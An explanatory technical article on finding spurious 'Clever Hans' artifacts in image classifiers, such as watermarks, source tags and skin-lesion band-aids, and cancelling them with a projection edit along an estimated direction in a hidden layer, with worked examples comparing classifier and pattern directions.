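# Removing a Spurious Feature from a Trained Network by Cancelling Its Direction in a Hidden Layer

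## What is a learned artifact, and why remove it from inside the network?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of several classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of simple numerical operations. A training procedure adjusts the settings of these operations over many labelled examples until the outputs match the labels. Training strengthens any pattern that helps match the labels, including accidental ones. If a watermark accompanies one class in the training pictures, the network can learn to treat the watermark as evidence for that class. An artifact is a feature that accompanies a class in the training data but is not a valid reason for predicting it. A picture with the artifact is an artifact sample, and a picture without it is a clean sample.

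One way to repair such a network is to edit it and leave the training data unchanged. An engineer runs examples with a yes/no label for the artifact through the network and uses the numbers they produce in one intermediate ("hidden") layer to estimate the direction in which the artifact shifts those numbers. A small step added after that layer then moves every input to the same position along that direction, one typical of samples without the artifact. The rest of the network is unchanged, but the numbers it receives no longer vary along that direction.

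The method comes from researchers in Berlin, at the Technische Universität and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute. In the preprint *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019) searched for artifacts in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and repaired only the training pictures. The expanded journal version, *Finding and removing Clever Hans* by Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022), includes the edit to the network itself. They named this edit Projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC; "projection edit" is a plainer name for it.

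### Two documented cases

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recounts the story of Clever Hans, a horse that was considered a scientific sensation around 1900 because he could supposedly count. He was actually responding to signals unrelated to arithmetic. Machine-learning researchers borrowed his name for models that give right answers for invalid reasons, and one of their best-known examples also involves horses.

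*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. The organisers had collected the images automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright mark, and for years neither they nor the contestants noticed the tags. When the researchers removed the tag from horse pictures, one classifier's confidence in "horse" dropped sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse".

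The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector model, an older design than a deep network, though retellings often omit this. The same team also trained a deep network on the same pictures, and removing the tag barely changed its output. That network relied on a different artifact. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the picture's borders, which a preprocessing step adds to make images square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. Finding an artifact in the data therefore doesn't establish that a given model uses it, which has to be checked in the model itself.

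The medical case involves a deep network from the start. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes a large set of skin-lesion photographs, and Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, point out that colourful patches appear in about half of the benign pictures and in none of the malignant ones. They call the patches band-aids. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, call them colour calibration charts. Whatever they are, they carry no information about the lesion. (They have company: *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also lists rulers, ink marks, hairs and dark corners as spurious concepts in skin-lesion images.)

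Nauta and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard network design from 2014, on these pictures and then pasted patches beside malignant lesions. Sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that the classifier flags, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. They also painted artificial skin over the patches in benign pictures. Specificity, the share of benign lesions that the classifier clears, fell from 0.999 to 0.788 on those pictures. The network evidently used other evidence to clear most benign lesions, but a patch could override the evidence for cancer.

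A network can learn to rely on a patch even when the lesion is visible in the same image. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point to simplicity bias, which means that when several cues predict the label, training tends to favour the ones that are easiest to fit. The patch, a bright ellipse of uniform colour, is much easier to fit than the texture of a melanoma.

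### Why test accuracy hides the reliance

Developers normally test a classifier on pictures it wasn't trained on. Those pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures, so the artifact appears with the same class in both. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *Class Artifact Compensation*, this leads developers to severely overestimate how well the model generalises. For example, many pictures in ImageNet's "jigsaw puzzle" class have a digital puzzle pattern pasted over them, in both the training and validation sets. When Anders and colleagues painted over the pattern in affected validation pictures, the predicted probability of the correct class fell by more than 0.9 on average for two variants of the pattern, and hardly at all for a third.

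An average can conceal the problem, as it does for the skin classifier. Specificity was 0.750 on the whole test set, but 0.999 for benign pictures with a patch and 0.537, not much better than chance, for those without one. Since 46% of the benign pictures have patches, the overall figure is roughly the weighted average of the two. The patch does not account for the whole gap. With the patches painted over, specificity on those pictures was still 0.788, and Nauta and colleagues suspect that patches tended to sit beside lesions that were easier to classify as benign anyway.

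Researchers therefore split the test data into groups, one for each combination of class and artifact label, and report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) splits ISIC into three groups: benign with a patch, benign without a patch, and cancerous. The fourth combination, cancerous with a patch, has no images, though a mistake there could be fatal. Small groups cause a milder problem, because accuracy on a few images is a noisy guide for choosing between models.

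A poisoned test set supplies the missing combination of class and artifact. The tester adds the artifact deliberately, often to every picture, and compares the network's accuracy on these pictures with its accuracy on the clean or original ones. Nauta and colleagues did this by pasting patches beside malignant lesions. Such a test can mislead if the pasted object covers something important, so they also painted plain skin over the same spots and saw no comparable drop in accuracy.

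A good repair should raise accuracy on the poisoned set and leave accuracy on clean pictures roughly unchanged. Accuracy on the original, unsorted test set is harder to interpret because the artifact helps the network there, so a successful repair may well lower it. Anders and colleagues note that such a drop is hard to distinguish from damage to the network.

Relevance heatmaps give a more direct view. Both Berlin studies compute them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a class score and works backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. The shares that reach the pixels add up to the class score. Colouring the picture by these shares shows which regions supported the answer, and this is how the source tag was found. Reading heatmaps one at a time can miss artifacts. A manual inspection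 covering all 20 classes missed the aeroplane padding, which Lapuschkin and colleagues found only after clustering the heatmaps by similarity, a procedure they named Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy).

### An artifact is not a backdoor

Security researchers study a related problem called a backdoor attack. An attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training pictures and changes their labels to a chosen class, so that adding the trigger to a picture later makes the network predict that class. An artifact can arise without an attacker or false labels, as with the tagged horse pictures, which are correctly labeled.

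A detector that finds backdoors can miss learned artifacts. Anders and colleagues showed this with two altered copies of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. To create an artifact in one copy, they stamped a 3×3-pixel patch on a quarter of the airplane pictures and left the labels alone. To create a backdoor in the other, they stamped the patch on a tenth of all pictures and relabelled those as airplanes. They trained a small network on each copy and ran an existing backdoor detector, which flags pictures whose internal activations are extreme along the direction in which the activations vary most. On a scale where 1.0 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing, the detector scored 1.0 on the backdoor and barely above 0.5 on the artifact.

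Their explanation seems right, though the networks in this demonstration were weak (both misclassified more than half of the unaltered validation pictures). In a backdoored picture, only the trigger agrees with the label, so it has to produce a signal strong enough to outweigh everything else. An artifact always appears alongside genuine features of the class, so it can be just one modest contribution among many. Statistics alone may also fail to identify which features are illegitimate. In ImageNet's "swimming trunks" class, the clusters that separated best contained valid trunks, while the artifact, bare male torsos, came third, and a person had to decide that a torso is not a reason to predict trunks.

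### What the usual remedies cost

The obvious fix, deleting the affected pictures and training again, helped only slightly when Rieger and colleagues tried it on ISIC. They discarded nearly half of the benign data, and the F1 score (a 0-to-1 measure that balances missed cancers against false alarms) on patch-free test pictures rose from 0.56 to 0.59. This fix also requires knowing whether each training picture contains the artifact.

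Retraining on altered pictures keeps the data. In their 2019 preprint, Anders and colleagues took five ImageNet classes, including "garbage truck", whose pictures often carry a yellow watermark in the bottom left corner. They pasted the watermark onto all the other training pictures, so that it no longer distinguished one class from the rest, and trained an existing network for ten more passes through the data. When every validation picture carried the watermark, this network scored 99.8%, compared with 96.4% for a network given the same extra training on unaltered pictures. The method requires an artifact that can be cut out and pasted, such as a watermark, so it does not work for a torso that appears in varying poses.

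Nauta and colleagues instead removed the patches from the training pictures, using a second network they had adapted to fill in realistic skin. The retrained classifier did better, but pasting patches beside malignant lesions still cut its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. This is possibly because its training pictures no longer contained patches, which left its response to them unpredictable. If so, removing an artifact from the training data does not guarantee that the network will ignore it later.

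A third kind of remedy marks the pixels that the network should not use. The method of Rieger and colleagues adds a penalty during training whenever the marked region contributes to the prediction. It reached the best F1 score in their comparison, 0.61, while an older method built on the same idea scored 0.46, worse than no correction. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that marking regions by hand can be very expensive. They automated the job by searching for regions unlike skin in colour, but when Nauta and colleagues reused the marks, they found that some did not fully cover the patch. An artifact such as an overall colour tint has no separate region to mark.

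By comparison, the projection edit takes little work. It needs one yes/no label per picture in a representative subset, but no outlines, altered images or retraining. SpRAy's clusters can supply the labels, but Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy handles complex features and very rare groups poorly, and that labelling by hand is often infeasible. The edit also leaves the network's weights unchanged, so it suppresses the artifact without making the network unlearn it.

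### The parts of the network that the edit touches

A network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a chosen hidden layer produces for an input is that input's activation vector, $a$. If the list has $d$ numbers, $a$ is a point in $d$-dimensional space. Everything after that layer is called the head, which turns activations into class scores.

A direction in this space is a vector $v$ of length 1. The dot product

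$$v \cdot a = v_1a_1 + v_2a_2 + \dots + v_da_d$$

gives the position of $a$ along $v$. With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $a = (2, 1)$, the position is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. Moving $a$ three units along $v$, to $(3.8, 3.4)$, raises the position to 5, while any move at right angles to $v$ leaves it at 2. The artifact direction is the $v$ along which the artifact supposedly shifts activations, and the projection edit sets $v \cdot a$ to one fixed value for every input. That a single direction captures the artifact is an assumption, and it can fail.

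Many networks, including VGG16, have layers that compute weighted sums followed by ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network computes a single weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Such a network is called piecewise-linear because its input space divides into many regions, each with its own weighted sum and constant. Anders and colleagues developed the projection edit for linear models and argued that it transfers to networks because they are piecewise-linear. The match is not exact, because a given step along $v$ changes a linear head's output by the same amount wherever the step begins, but this holds for a piecewise-linear head only while the step stays inside one region.

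## How is the artifact's direction found?

An engineer has to estimate the artifact direction $v$ from the activation vectors that labelled pictures produce at the chosen layer, because no single parameter of the network contains it. The engineer uses a formula to compute a direction from two sets of these vectors, one from artifact samples and one from clean samples, then divides the result by its length to get a unit vector. Researchers use two formulas for this, and the directions they produce can differ by 45 degrees even in a very simple case.

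### Labelling the pictures

Someone who already knows about the artifact can label examples by hand. In Adience, a collection of face photographs, many men but few women wear shirt collars. Anders and colleagues selected two sets of male faces by hand, one with collars and one without.

SpRAy, the heatmap-clustering procedure that exposed the aeroplane padding, can propose labels when nobody knows what to look for. It links each picture's heatmap to the most similar heatmaps in the same class, then builds a matrix called the graph Laplacian from these links. A few of the matrix's eigenvectors (vectors that the matrix only stretches or shrinks) give each picture a short list of coordinates. Pictures with similar heatmaps get similar coordinates, so a standard clustering algorithm can group them.

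In the original version, a person judged the number of clusters in each class, which is impractical for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Anders and colleagues added a score that is high when the clusters lie far apart relative to their spread, and ranked the classes by it. They then checked some classes by eye. Among the 20 top-scoring classes, the score was a good guide to which ones had an artifact. Among 63 random classes and the 20 lowest-scoring ones, it did little better than chance, so a class with a low score may still have an artifact.

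The same team ran a test with a known artifact. They coloured a fifth of the pictures of one digit in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and trained a network on the result, repeating this for each of the ten digits. For most digits where the network had learned to rely on the colour, the coloured and plain pictures separated clearly. The digit 8 was an exception, as its network often mistook other coloured digits for eights, yet the score stayed close to zero.

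Once a person has decided that a cluster shows an artifact, pictures in the cluster are labelled $q = 1$ and the rest $q = 0$. Delzer and Bender use the same kind of label, and point out that the choice of which value counts as 1 is arbitrary for features like background colour or object size, which are never simply absent.

### Why both sets come from the same class

Comparing tagged horse pictures with untagged horse pictures leaves the tag as the main difference between the two sets. If the untagged set instead contained pictures of everything, the sets would also differ in how many horses they showed. The estimated direction would then point partly towards "horse", mixing the tag with features the network should use to predict that class.

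A direction estimated within one class reflects how the artifact looks in that class and may fit other classes less well. The collar direction that Anders and colleagues estimated from male faces picked out collars on women much less precisely. Staying within one class also doesn't help when another feature in that class tends to appear with the artifact. In ImageNet's "stole" class, every picture with rounded corners shows the same person in the same blue stole, so it is impossible to tell from the examples alone whether the resulting direction represents the corners or the stole.

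### Two formulas for the direction

The usual method comes from research on interpreting networks. In 2018, Kim and colleagues proposed representing a human concept, such as stripes, by a direction in a hidden layer, which they named a concept activation vector (CAV). To find it, one trains a linear classifier to distinguish the activation vectors of pictures that contain the concept from those of pictures that don't. The classifier computes $w \cdot a + b$, where $a$ is a picture's activation vector and the weight vector $w$ is the CAV, and predicts that the concept is present when the result is positive.

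Anders and colleagues used this method for artifacts. Their linear classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary to leave a wide gap between the two groups while penalising points that fall on the wrong side. Other researchers use logistic, ridge or lasso regression, which differ in how they penalise errors and large weights. All of these methods give a classifier direction.

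Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, turned the prediction round. Instead of predicting the label from the activations, they predict the activations from the label, by fitting $a \approx q\,h + c$ with least squares. The best $h$ is

$$h = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, q)}{\operatorname{var}(q)},$$

where the covariance measures, for each activation separately, how it varies together with the label. This is the pattern direction. With a yes/no label it reduces to something very simple. Let $p$ be the share of artifact samples, $\mu_1$ their mean activation vector and $\mu_0$ the mean of the clean samples. Then

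$$\operatorname{cov}(a,q) = p\mu_1 - p\,\big(p\mu_1 + (1-p)\mu_0\big) = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

and since $\operatorname{var}(q) = p(1-p)$, the pattern direction is $h = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, the difference of the two means. It involves no training and no settings to tune. (Anders and colleagues had in fact used this difference in a two-dimensional illustration, before switching to the SVM for real networks.)

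### Why the formulas disagree

The explanation comes from a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, which Pahde and colleagues build on. It distinguishes filters from patterns. A filter combines measurements to recover a signal, and a pattern describes how the signal appears in the measurements.

Suppose one microphone picks up a speaker and a humming fan, while another picks up only the fan. The best way to recover the voice is to subtract the second recording from the first. The second microphone therefore gets a large weight even though it picks up no voice, so the weights don't reliably show which recordings contain the voice.

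The same thing can happen in a hidden layer. Take a layer with two activations and let

$$a = q\,(1,0) + d\,(1,1),$$

where $q$ is the artifact label and $d$ is a useful feature that varies independently of it. The artifact shifts only the first activation, so the true artifact direction is $(1,0)$. The useful feature shifts both. If $q$ and $d$ can each be 0 or 1, there are four kinds of picture:

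| $q$ | $d$ | $a$ | $a_1 - a_2$ | $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |

In every row, $a_1 - a_2$ equals $q$, so a linear classifier can recover $q$ exactly with weights proportional to $(1,-1)$. With any other ratio, its output would also depend on $d$. The pattern direction is the difference between the class means. Clean samples average $(0.5, 0.5)$ and artifact samples average $(1.5, 0.5)$, so the difference is $(1,0)$, which is the true direction. The cosine of the angle between $(1,-1)$ and $(1,0)$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the two directions are 45 degrees apart.

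Both answers are correct, but for different purposes. The direction $(1,-1)$ is better for detecting whether a picture contains the artifact. In the last column of the table, a clean picture with the useful feature and an artifact picture without it both score 1 along $(1,0)$, so that direction can't tell them apart. But the projection edit needs the direction in which the artifact moves activations, which is $(1,0)$, because an edit along $(1,-1)$ would leave part of the artifact behind.

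The weights of a classifier fitted by ordinary least squares are exactly proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}h$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how they vary together. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ tilts $h$ to cancel other variation in the activations, so the two formulas give the same direction only if the multiplication doesn't change the direction of $h$.

Real activations also contain noise, which softens the effect. Pahde and colleagues analyse a version of this example in which the distractor (their word for anything unrelated to the label) can lie at any angle, and random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ affects both activations. Put the distractor at 45 degrees, with variance 1 along its own direction. The weights that let through the least unwanted variation are then proportional to

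$$\left(1,\; -\frac{0.5}{\sigma^2 + 0.5}\right).$$

Without noise, this is $(1,-1)$ again. With $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, it is $(1,-0.5)$, about 27 degrees from the true direction, and the angle shrinks further as the noise grows. They also prove that letting through less variation improves the expected fit of a logistic regression, which is why training favours the tilted weights.

The direction found also depends on the scale of each activation. If one activation's scale is 1,000 times larger than the others', the artifact's effect on it is also 1,000 times larger, and the pattern direction tilts toward that activation, while the direction from an unpenalised logistic regression tilts away from it because a weight 1,000 times smaller gives the same output. Rescaling the activations first would help, but according to Pahde and colleagues, people commonly skip this step.

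The pattern direction can also be wrong, because it relies on $d$ being independent of $q$. If $d$ is larger by $\beta$ on average in artifact samples, the difference of means becomes $(1,0) + \beta(1,1)$. With $\beta = 0.5$ that is $(1.5, 0.5)$, about 18 degrees from the correct $(1,0)$, while the classifier direction stays at $(1,-1)$ because $a_1 - a_2$ still equals $q$. Comparing tagged horses with pictures of all kinds would make $\beta$ very large for every feature of a horse. The blue stole is an example of the same problem within a single class.

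### How far apart they are in trained networks

Measuring the error of an estimated direction requires knowing the true direction. Pahde and colleagues found it by adding the artifact to each picture and recording how the activation vector changed. They then computed the cosine similarity between this change and the estimated direction, and averaged it over all pictures. The similarity is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

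They built three datasets for the purpose. In one, they added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in ISIC 2019, and in another they brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one class of a bone-age dataset. The third, FunnyBirds, consists of synthetic birds. They defined each of its ten classes by a single part, such as the wings or the beak, and varied the other parts at random. In VGG16, the pattern direction matched the true change better than an SVM direction at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. The SVM direction was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it, as expected from the worked example. Rescaling the activations improved the SVM direction, but the pattern direction still matched the true change better.

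*From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test, also on VGG16. The artifacts were the brightness change, a timestamp on ImageNet pictures, and a nearly invisible alteration of the pixel values in ISIC. The pattern direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the average change over all pictures (an angle of less than 26 degrees), while the directions from SVM, ridge, lasso and logistic regression all stayed below 0.6 (more than 53 degrees). Every method had lower similarity to the changes in individual pictures, partly because a black timestamp on a dark background changes almost nothing.

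These tests somewhat favour the pattern direction. A difference of means is correct when little else in the pictures varies with the artifact, which was presumably true here because the researchers inserted the artifacts themselves. An artifact that arose by accident may occur together with other features.

A better direction should also give a better repair. Pahde and colleagues tested this by retraining the network with a penalty on any sensitivity to $v$, a method related to the projection edit. In VGG16, 62% of the relevance in the affected pictures originally fell on the timestamp. Retraining with the four classifier directions reduced this to between 54% and 60%, while retraining with the pattern direction reduced it to 26%. For the real band-aids in ISIC, the share fell from 51% to between 43% and 50% with the classifier directions, and to 31% with the pattern direction.

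The accuracy results were more mixed. Pahde and colleagues also corrected ResNet18, another standard design, and tested it with a timestamp on every picture. Its accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.73 with the pattern direction and to at most 0.60 with the others. On clean pictures, however, the pattern direction lowered its accuracy by 8 percentage points (0.84 to 0.76), far more than any classifier direction did. On the brightened X-rays, logistic regression gave higher accuracy than the pattern direction (0.74 versus 0.67). They suggest that other relevant signals may have correlated with the artifact there. For the band-aids, no direction improved the accuracy of ResNet18, which had barely relied on them.

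### Checking a direction and choosing the layer

Few engineers have paired images of a naturally occurring artifact, so they need other checks. Anders and colleagues cut the network off after the chosen layer and attach the linear classifier that produced $v$. The resulting small network outputs only whether a picture contains the artifact, and layer-wise relevance propagation can produce a heatmap for that output. If $v$ represents the band-aid, the heatmap should highlight only the band-aid.

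They used these heatmaps to compare layers. In VGG16, the heatmap for the band-aid direction was diffuse at the fourth layer, with some relevance on the mole, and precise at the tenth. The tenth layer also gave the best heatmap for the mannequin's head in the "stole" pictures, which appears in various places and poses. For a stock image of a laptop lid, always drawn from the same angle, the fourth layer's heatmap showed the whole outline, while the tenth's showed only the corners. An early layer seems to work better for simple artifacts that stay in the same place, and a late layer for complex ones, though the best layer varies by artifact.

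Another check is to add $v$ to the activations of every picture and see whether the predicted probability of the artifact's class rises. With the band-aid direction at the tenth layer, the average probability of "melanocytic nevus", the benign class in which the band-aids occur, rose from 0.51 to 0.94. At the input layer, it fell to zero, so the direction found there was useless. A rise shows that $v$ matters for the class, but a direction representing the mole itself would also pass this test.

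Heatmaps can mislead as well. When Dreyer and colleagues drew them for their three inserted artifacts, the pattern, ridge and SVM directions all highlighted the artifact, even though two of the three directions were more than 53 degrees from the true one. Similarly, in the microphone example, the weights that recover the voice perfectly are still the wrong weights for describing it. When an artifact can be cut out and pasted onto clean pictures, it is worth making paired images and measuring the angle, although Pahde and colleagues warn that their automatic cutting made errors.

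Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) argue in *Probing the Probes* that a classifier's accuracy in telling artifact samples from clean ones on new pictures, the most obvious check, doesn't show that it has found the artifact. They studied 148 everyday objects in ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18, and trained a linear classifier (a "probe") for each on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then ran the horse probe, for example, on further pictures without horses until it had wrongly flagged 50, and trained a new probe with those 50 in place of the horse pictures.

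The new probe's training data contained no horses. Averaged over all the objects, probes trained this way still classified 74% of test pictures correctly, compared with 81% for normal probes and 50% for guessing. Their directions were also close to those of the normal probes, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to occur in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

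Some of this overlap probably comes from how the pictures were selected. If a decent horse probe wrongly detects a horse in a picture, the picture may well show a cow, and the features cows share with horses are hardly accidents of the background. The visualisations are harder to explain this way. The direction for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the direction for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly to detect sky.

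Anders and colleagues saw the same thing with their collars, where the heatmaps also showed a little relevance on uncovered ears. Switching to the pattern direction wouldn't obviously help, since a feature that tends to appear with the artifact also shifts the difference of means. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found their pattern and classifier directions surprisingly similar, with typically indistinguishable visualisations, whereas the Berlin researchers measured large differences. The two groups used different networks, concepts and numbers of pictures, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. One possible cause is the small samples in the ResNet50 study. With only 100 pictures and far more activations than that, many boundaries separate the training examples perfectly, and the one with the widest margin may be close to a plain difference of means.

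Preventing the probes from using position did help. VGG16 and ResNet50 consist mostly of convolutional layers, which produce a map for each feature of where it occurs in the picture. Ordinary probes give every spot on the map its own weight. Summing each map first leaves one weight per feature, and these probes were much less prone to the trick with the upper corners. This may not work as well for a watermark that is always in the same corner, because its position helps identify it.

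They also tried subtracting the trap probe's direction from the normal probe's direction, which made roads and vegetation far less prominent in the direction for "car". They caution that this may work no better than training the probe on more of the pictures that fool it. For the rounded corners, that would mean finding pictures of the blue stole with square corners, if ImageNet has any, and labelling them clean.

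## How does the edit cancel the direction?

Besides the artifact direction $v$, the projection edit needs a reference point $z$, which is an activation vector typical of pictures without the artifact. Anders and colleagues use the mean of the clean samples. The edit then replaces every activation vector $a$ with

$$a' = a - v\,\big(v\cdot(a-z)\big).$$

The formula first subtracts the reference point $z$ from the picture's activations $a$. The dot product of this difference with $v$ is the offset, a single number that measures how far $a$ lies from $z$ along $v$. Multiplying $v$ by the offset gives a step of that length along $v$, and subtracting this step from $a$ removes the offset.

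Suppose $v=(0.6, 0.8)$, $z=(1,2)$ and a picture produces $a=(5,5)$. Then $a-z=(4,3)$, and the offset is $0.6\times4+0.8\times3=4.8$. Subtracting $4.8\,v=(2.88, 3.84)$ from $a$ gives $a'=(2.12, 1.16)$. The position of $a'$ along $v$ is 2.2, the same as that of $z$. The edit doesn't change the position at right angles to $v$, along $(0.8,-0.6)$, which is 1 for both $a$ and $a'$.

Suppose this picture contains the artifact and would have produced $(2,1)$ without it. The two vectors differ by $(3,4)$, which is five units along $v$. The clean version has an offset of $-0.2$, so the edit moves it 0.2 units along $v$, to the same point, $(2.12, 1.16)$. The head receives identical activations for both versions, so it can't respond to the artifact.

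The edit sets the position of $(5,5)$ along $v$ to a typical clean value. It doesn't recover the clean activations $(2,1)$, because we can't tell from $(5,5)$ how much of that position came from the artifact. Anders and colleagues similarly note that adding an opaque watermark to an image is easier than removing it, because the watermark destroys the pixels underneath.

The size of the step has to depend on the picture. Subtracting a fixed five units along $v$ from every picture would turn $(5,5)$ into $(2,1)$, but it would also turn $(2,1)$ into $(-1,-3)$, and the head could still separate the two versions. Dreyer and colleagues make this dependence explicit by writing the edit as a shift along $v$ whose strength varies with the input.

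A few details matter to anyone implementing this. The vector $v$ must have length 1, since doubling it would quadruple the step. Reversing $v$ makes no difference, because it appears twice. The reference point matters only through the number $v\cdot z$, so any other $z$ with position 2.2 would give the same edit. Anders and colleagues write the formula as

$$a' = (I - vv^{T})\,a + vv^{T}z,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $vv^{T}$ is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector along $v$. A later passage of their preprint prints the last term with a minus sign. That is presumably a misprint, since it would send every picture in the example to position $-2.2$.

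### What an inaccurate direction leaves behind

The edit cancels the artifact completely only if $v$ is exactly the direction in which the artifact shifts activations. If the angle between $v$ and the shift is $\theta$, the edit removes the part of the shift along $v$ and leaves a remainder $\sin\theta$ times as long as the original shift.

This remainder shrinks slowly as the direction improves. At a cosine similarity of 0.6, 80% of the shift's length remains after the edit, and at 0.9, 44% remains. The classifier directions that Dreyer and colleagues tested all scored below 0.6, so an edit along any of them would have left more than 80% of the average shift in place.

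The remainder can also resemble a useful feature. In the earlier example with two activations, editing along the classifier direction $(1,-1)$ turns the artifact's shift of $(1,0)$ into $(0.5,0.5)$, which is half of the useful feature's shift of $(1,1)$. The damage depends on the head, because even a long remainder is harmless if the head gives it no weight.

### The edit inside a linear classifier

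Anders and colleagues explain the edit with logistic regression, which computes a score $w\cdot a+b$ and converts it to a probability. With only two classes, a positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Putting the edited activations into the score gives

$$w\cdot a' + b = w\cdot a - (w\cdot v)(v\cdot a) + (w\cdot v)(v\cdot z) + b.$$

Collecting the terms that contain $a$ turns this into an ordinary linear score, $w'\cdot a+b'$, with

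$$w' = (I - vv^{T})\,w = w-(w\cdot v)\,v, \qquad b' = b + (w\cdot v)(v\cdot z).$$

The score rises by $w\cdot v$ for each unit along $v$, so $w\cdot v$ measures the classifier's reliance on the artifact. The new weights $w'$ are the old weights $w$ without their component along $v$. Since $v\cdot v=1$, we get $w'\cdot v = w\cdot v - w\cdot v = 0$, so moving an input along $v$ no longer changes its score. The new bias adds back what the position of $z$ along $v$ used to contribute.

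We can picture the edit as moving the inputs while the decision boundary (the set of points with score zero) stays fixed or, equivalently, as changing the boundary while the inputs stay fixed. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer et al., 2024) uses the first view in a three-dimensional demonstration, where the data points move while a small trained network keeps its weights and boundary. The second view makes it easier to see what the choice of $z$ does.

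In a made-up example, the first activation responds to the artifact and the second to a valid difference between classes A and B, so $v=(1,0)$. Clean pictures average $(1,4)$ in class A and $(1,0)$ in class B. One in eight class-A pictures has the artifact, which adds 8 to the first activation. A classifier with $w=(1,2)$ and $b=-6$ predicts A when the score is positive.

This classifier looks fine on ordinary data. The average clean A picture scores 3, the average clean B picture scores $-5$, and the artifact only raises the scores of the A pictures. But adding the artifact to the average B picture produces $(9,0)$, which also scores 3, so the classifier gets it wrong. With the clean mean as the reference point, the edit changes the weights to $(0,2)$ and the bias to $-5$. The B picture then scores $-5$ with or without the artifact.

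Anders and colleagues trained a logistic regression on artificial points arranged in much the same way. Without an artifact, the boundary lay midway between the two classes, perpendicular to the direction separating them. An artifact in one class tilted the boundary, although the classifier still got every point right. The edit removed the tilt.

### How the reference point moves the boundary

The reference point appears in the formula for $b'$ but not in the one for $w'$. Changing $z$ therefore slides the edited boundary without turning it. In the example, the edited score is $2a_2-6+v\cdot z$, where $a_2$ is the second activation. Three choices of $z$ give these results:

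| Reference point | $v\cdot z$ | Score of average clean A | Score of average clean B | Boundary at $a_2=$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 | −6 | 3 |
| Mean of clean A pictures | 1 | 3 | −5 | 2.5 |
| Mean of all A pictures | 2 | 4 | −4 | 2 |

Setting $z$ to zero is simplest because the last term of the formula disappears. But clean pictures in the example have position 1 along $v$, which gave them one unit of evidence for class A in the original classifier. With $z=0$, every clean picture loses this unit and the boundary moves towards class A, so some clean A pictures near the boundary could change class even though they never contained the artifact. Zero is safe only if clean pictures average about zero along $v$.

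With the clean mean, the edit leaves both clean scores unchanged. The boundary is still closer to class A (the midpoint between the classes is 2), because that is where the original, tilted boundary crossed the position of the clean pictures.

Including the artifact samples in the mean moves the boundary further towards class B. The boundary lands exactly on the midpoint here only because of the numbers in this example. In general, its position depends on how common and how strong the artifact is.

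Anders and colleagues knew that the clean mean leaves the boundary off-centre, and they mention the mean of all class-A samples as a way to correct it. They chose the clean mean anyway to keep the classifier's output for clean samples the same. This seems the right priority for a repair, since centring the boundary better would change the scores of pictures that had nothing wrong with them.

The edit changes the score of a clean picture by $-(w\cdot v)\big(v\cdot(a-z)\big)$. If $z$ is the mean of the clean samples, these changes average to zero over those samples. Every clean picture keeps its score only if they all have the same position along $v$ or the classifier already ignores that direction. Anders and colleagues derive this shared position from the assumption, which they call strong, that the network represents every other concept at right angles to $v$.

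A deeper piecewise-linear head has a different $w$ in each region, so this formula for the change in score holds there only if the edit leaves the picture's activations in the same region.

### Several artifacts at once

A dataset can contain more than one artifact. In the ISIC skin-lesion pictures, Bareeva and colleagues corrected for band-aids, skin markers and light reflections together. They place the artifact directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$ and use

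$$a' = a - V\,(V^{T}V)^{-1}V^{T}(a-z).$$

Here $z$ is the mean of the samples that contain none of the artifacts. Using the mean of all pictures without a band-aid would add a little of the skin marker to every edited activation, because some of those pictures show skin markers.

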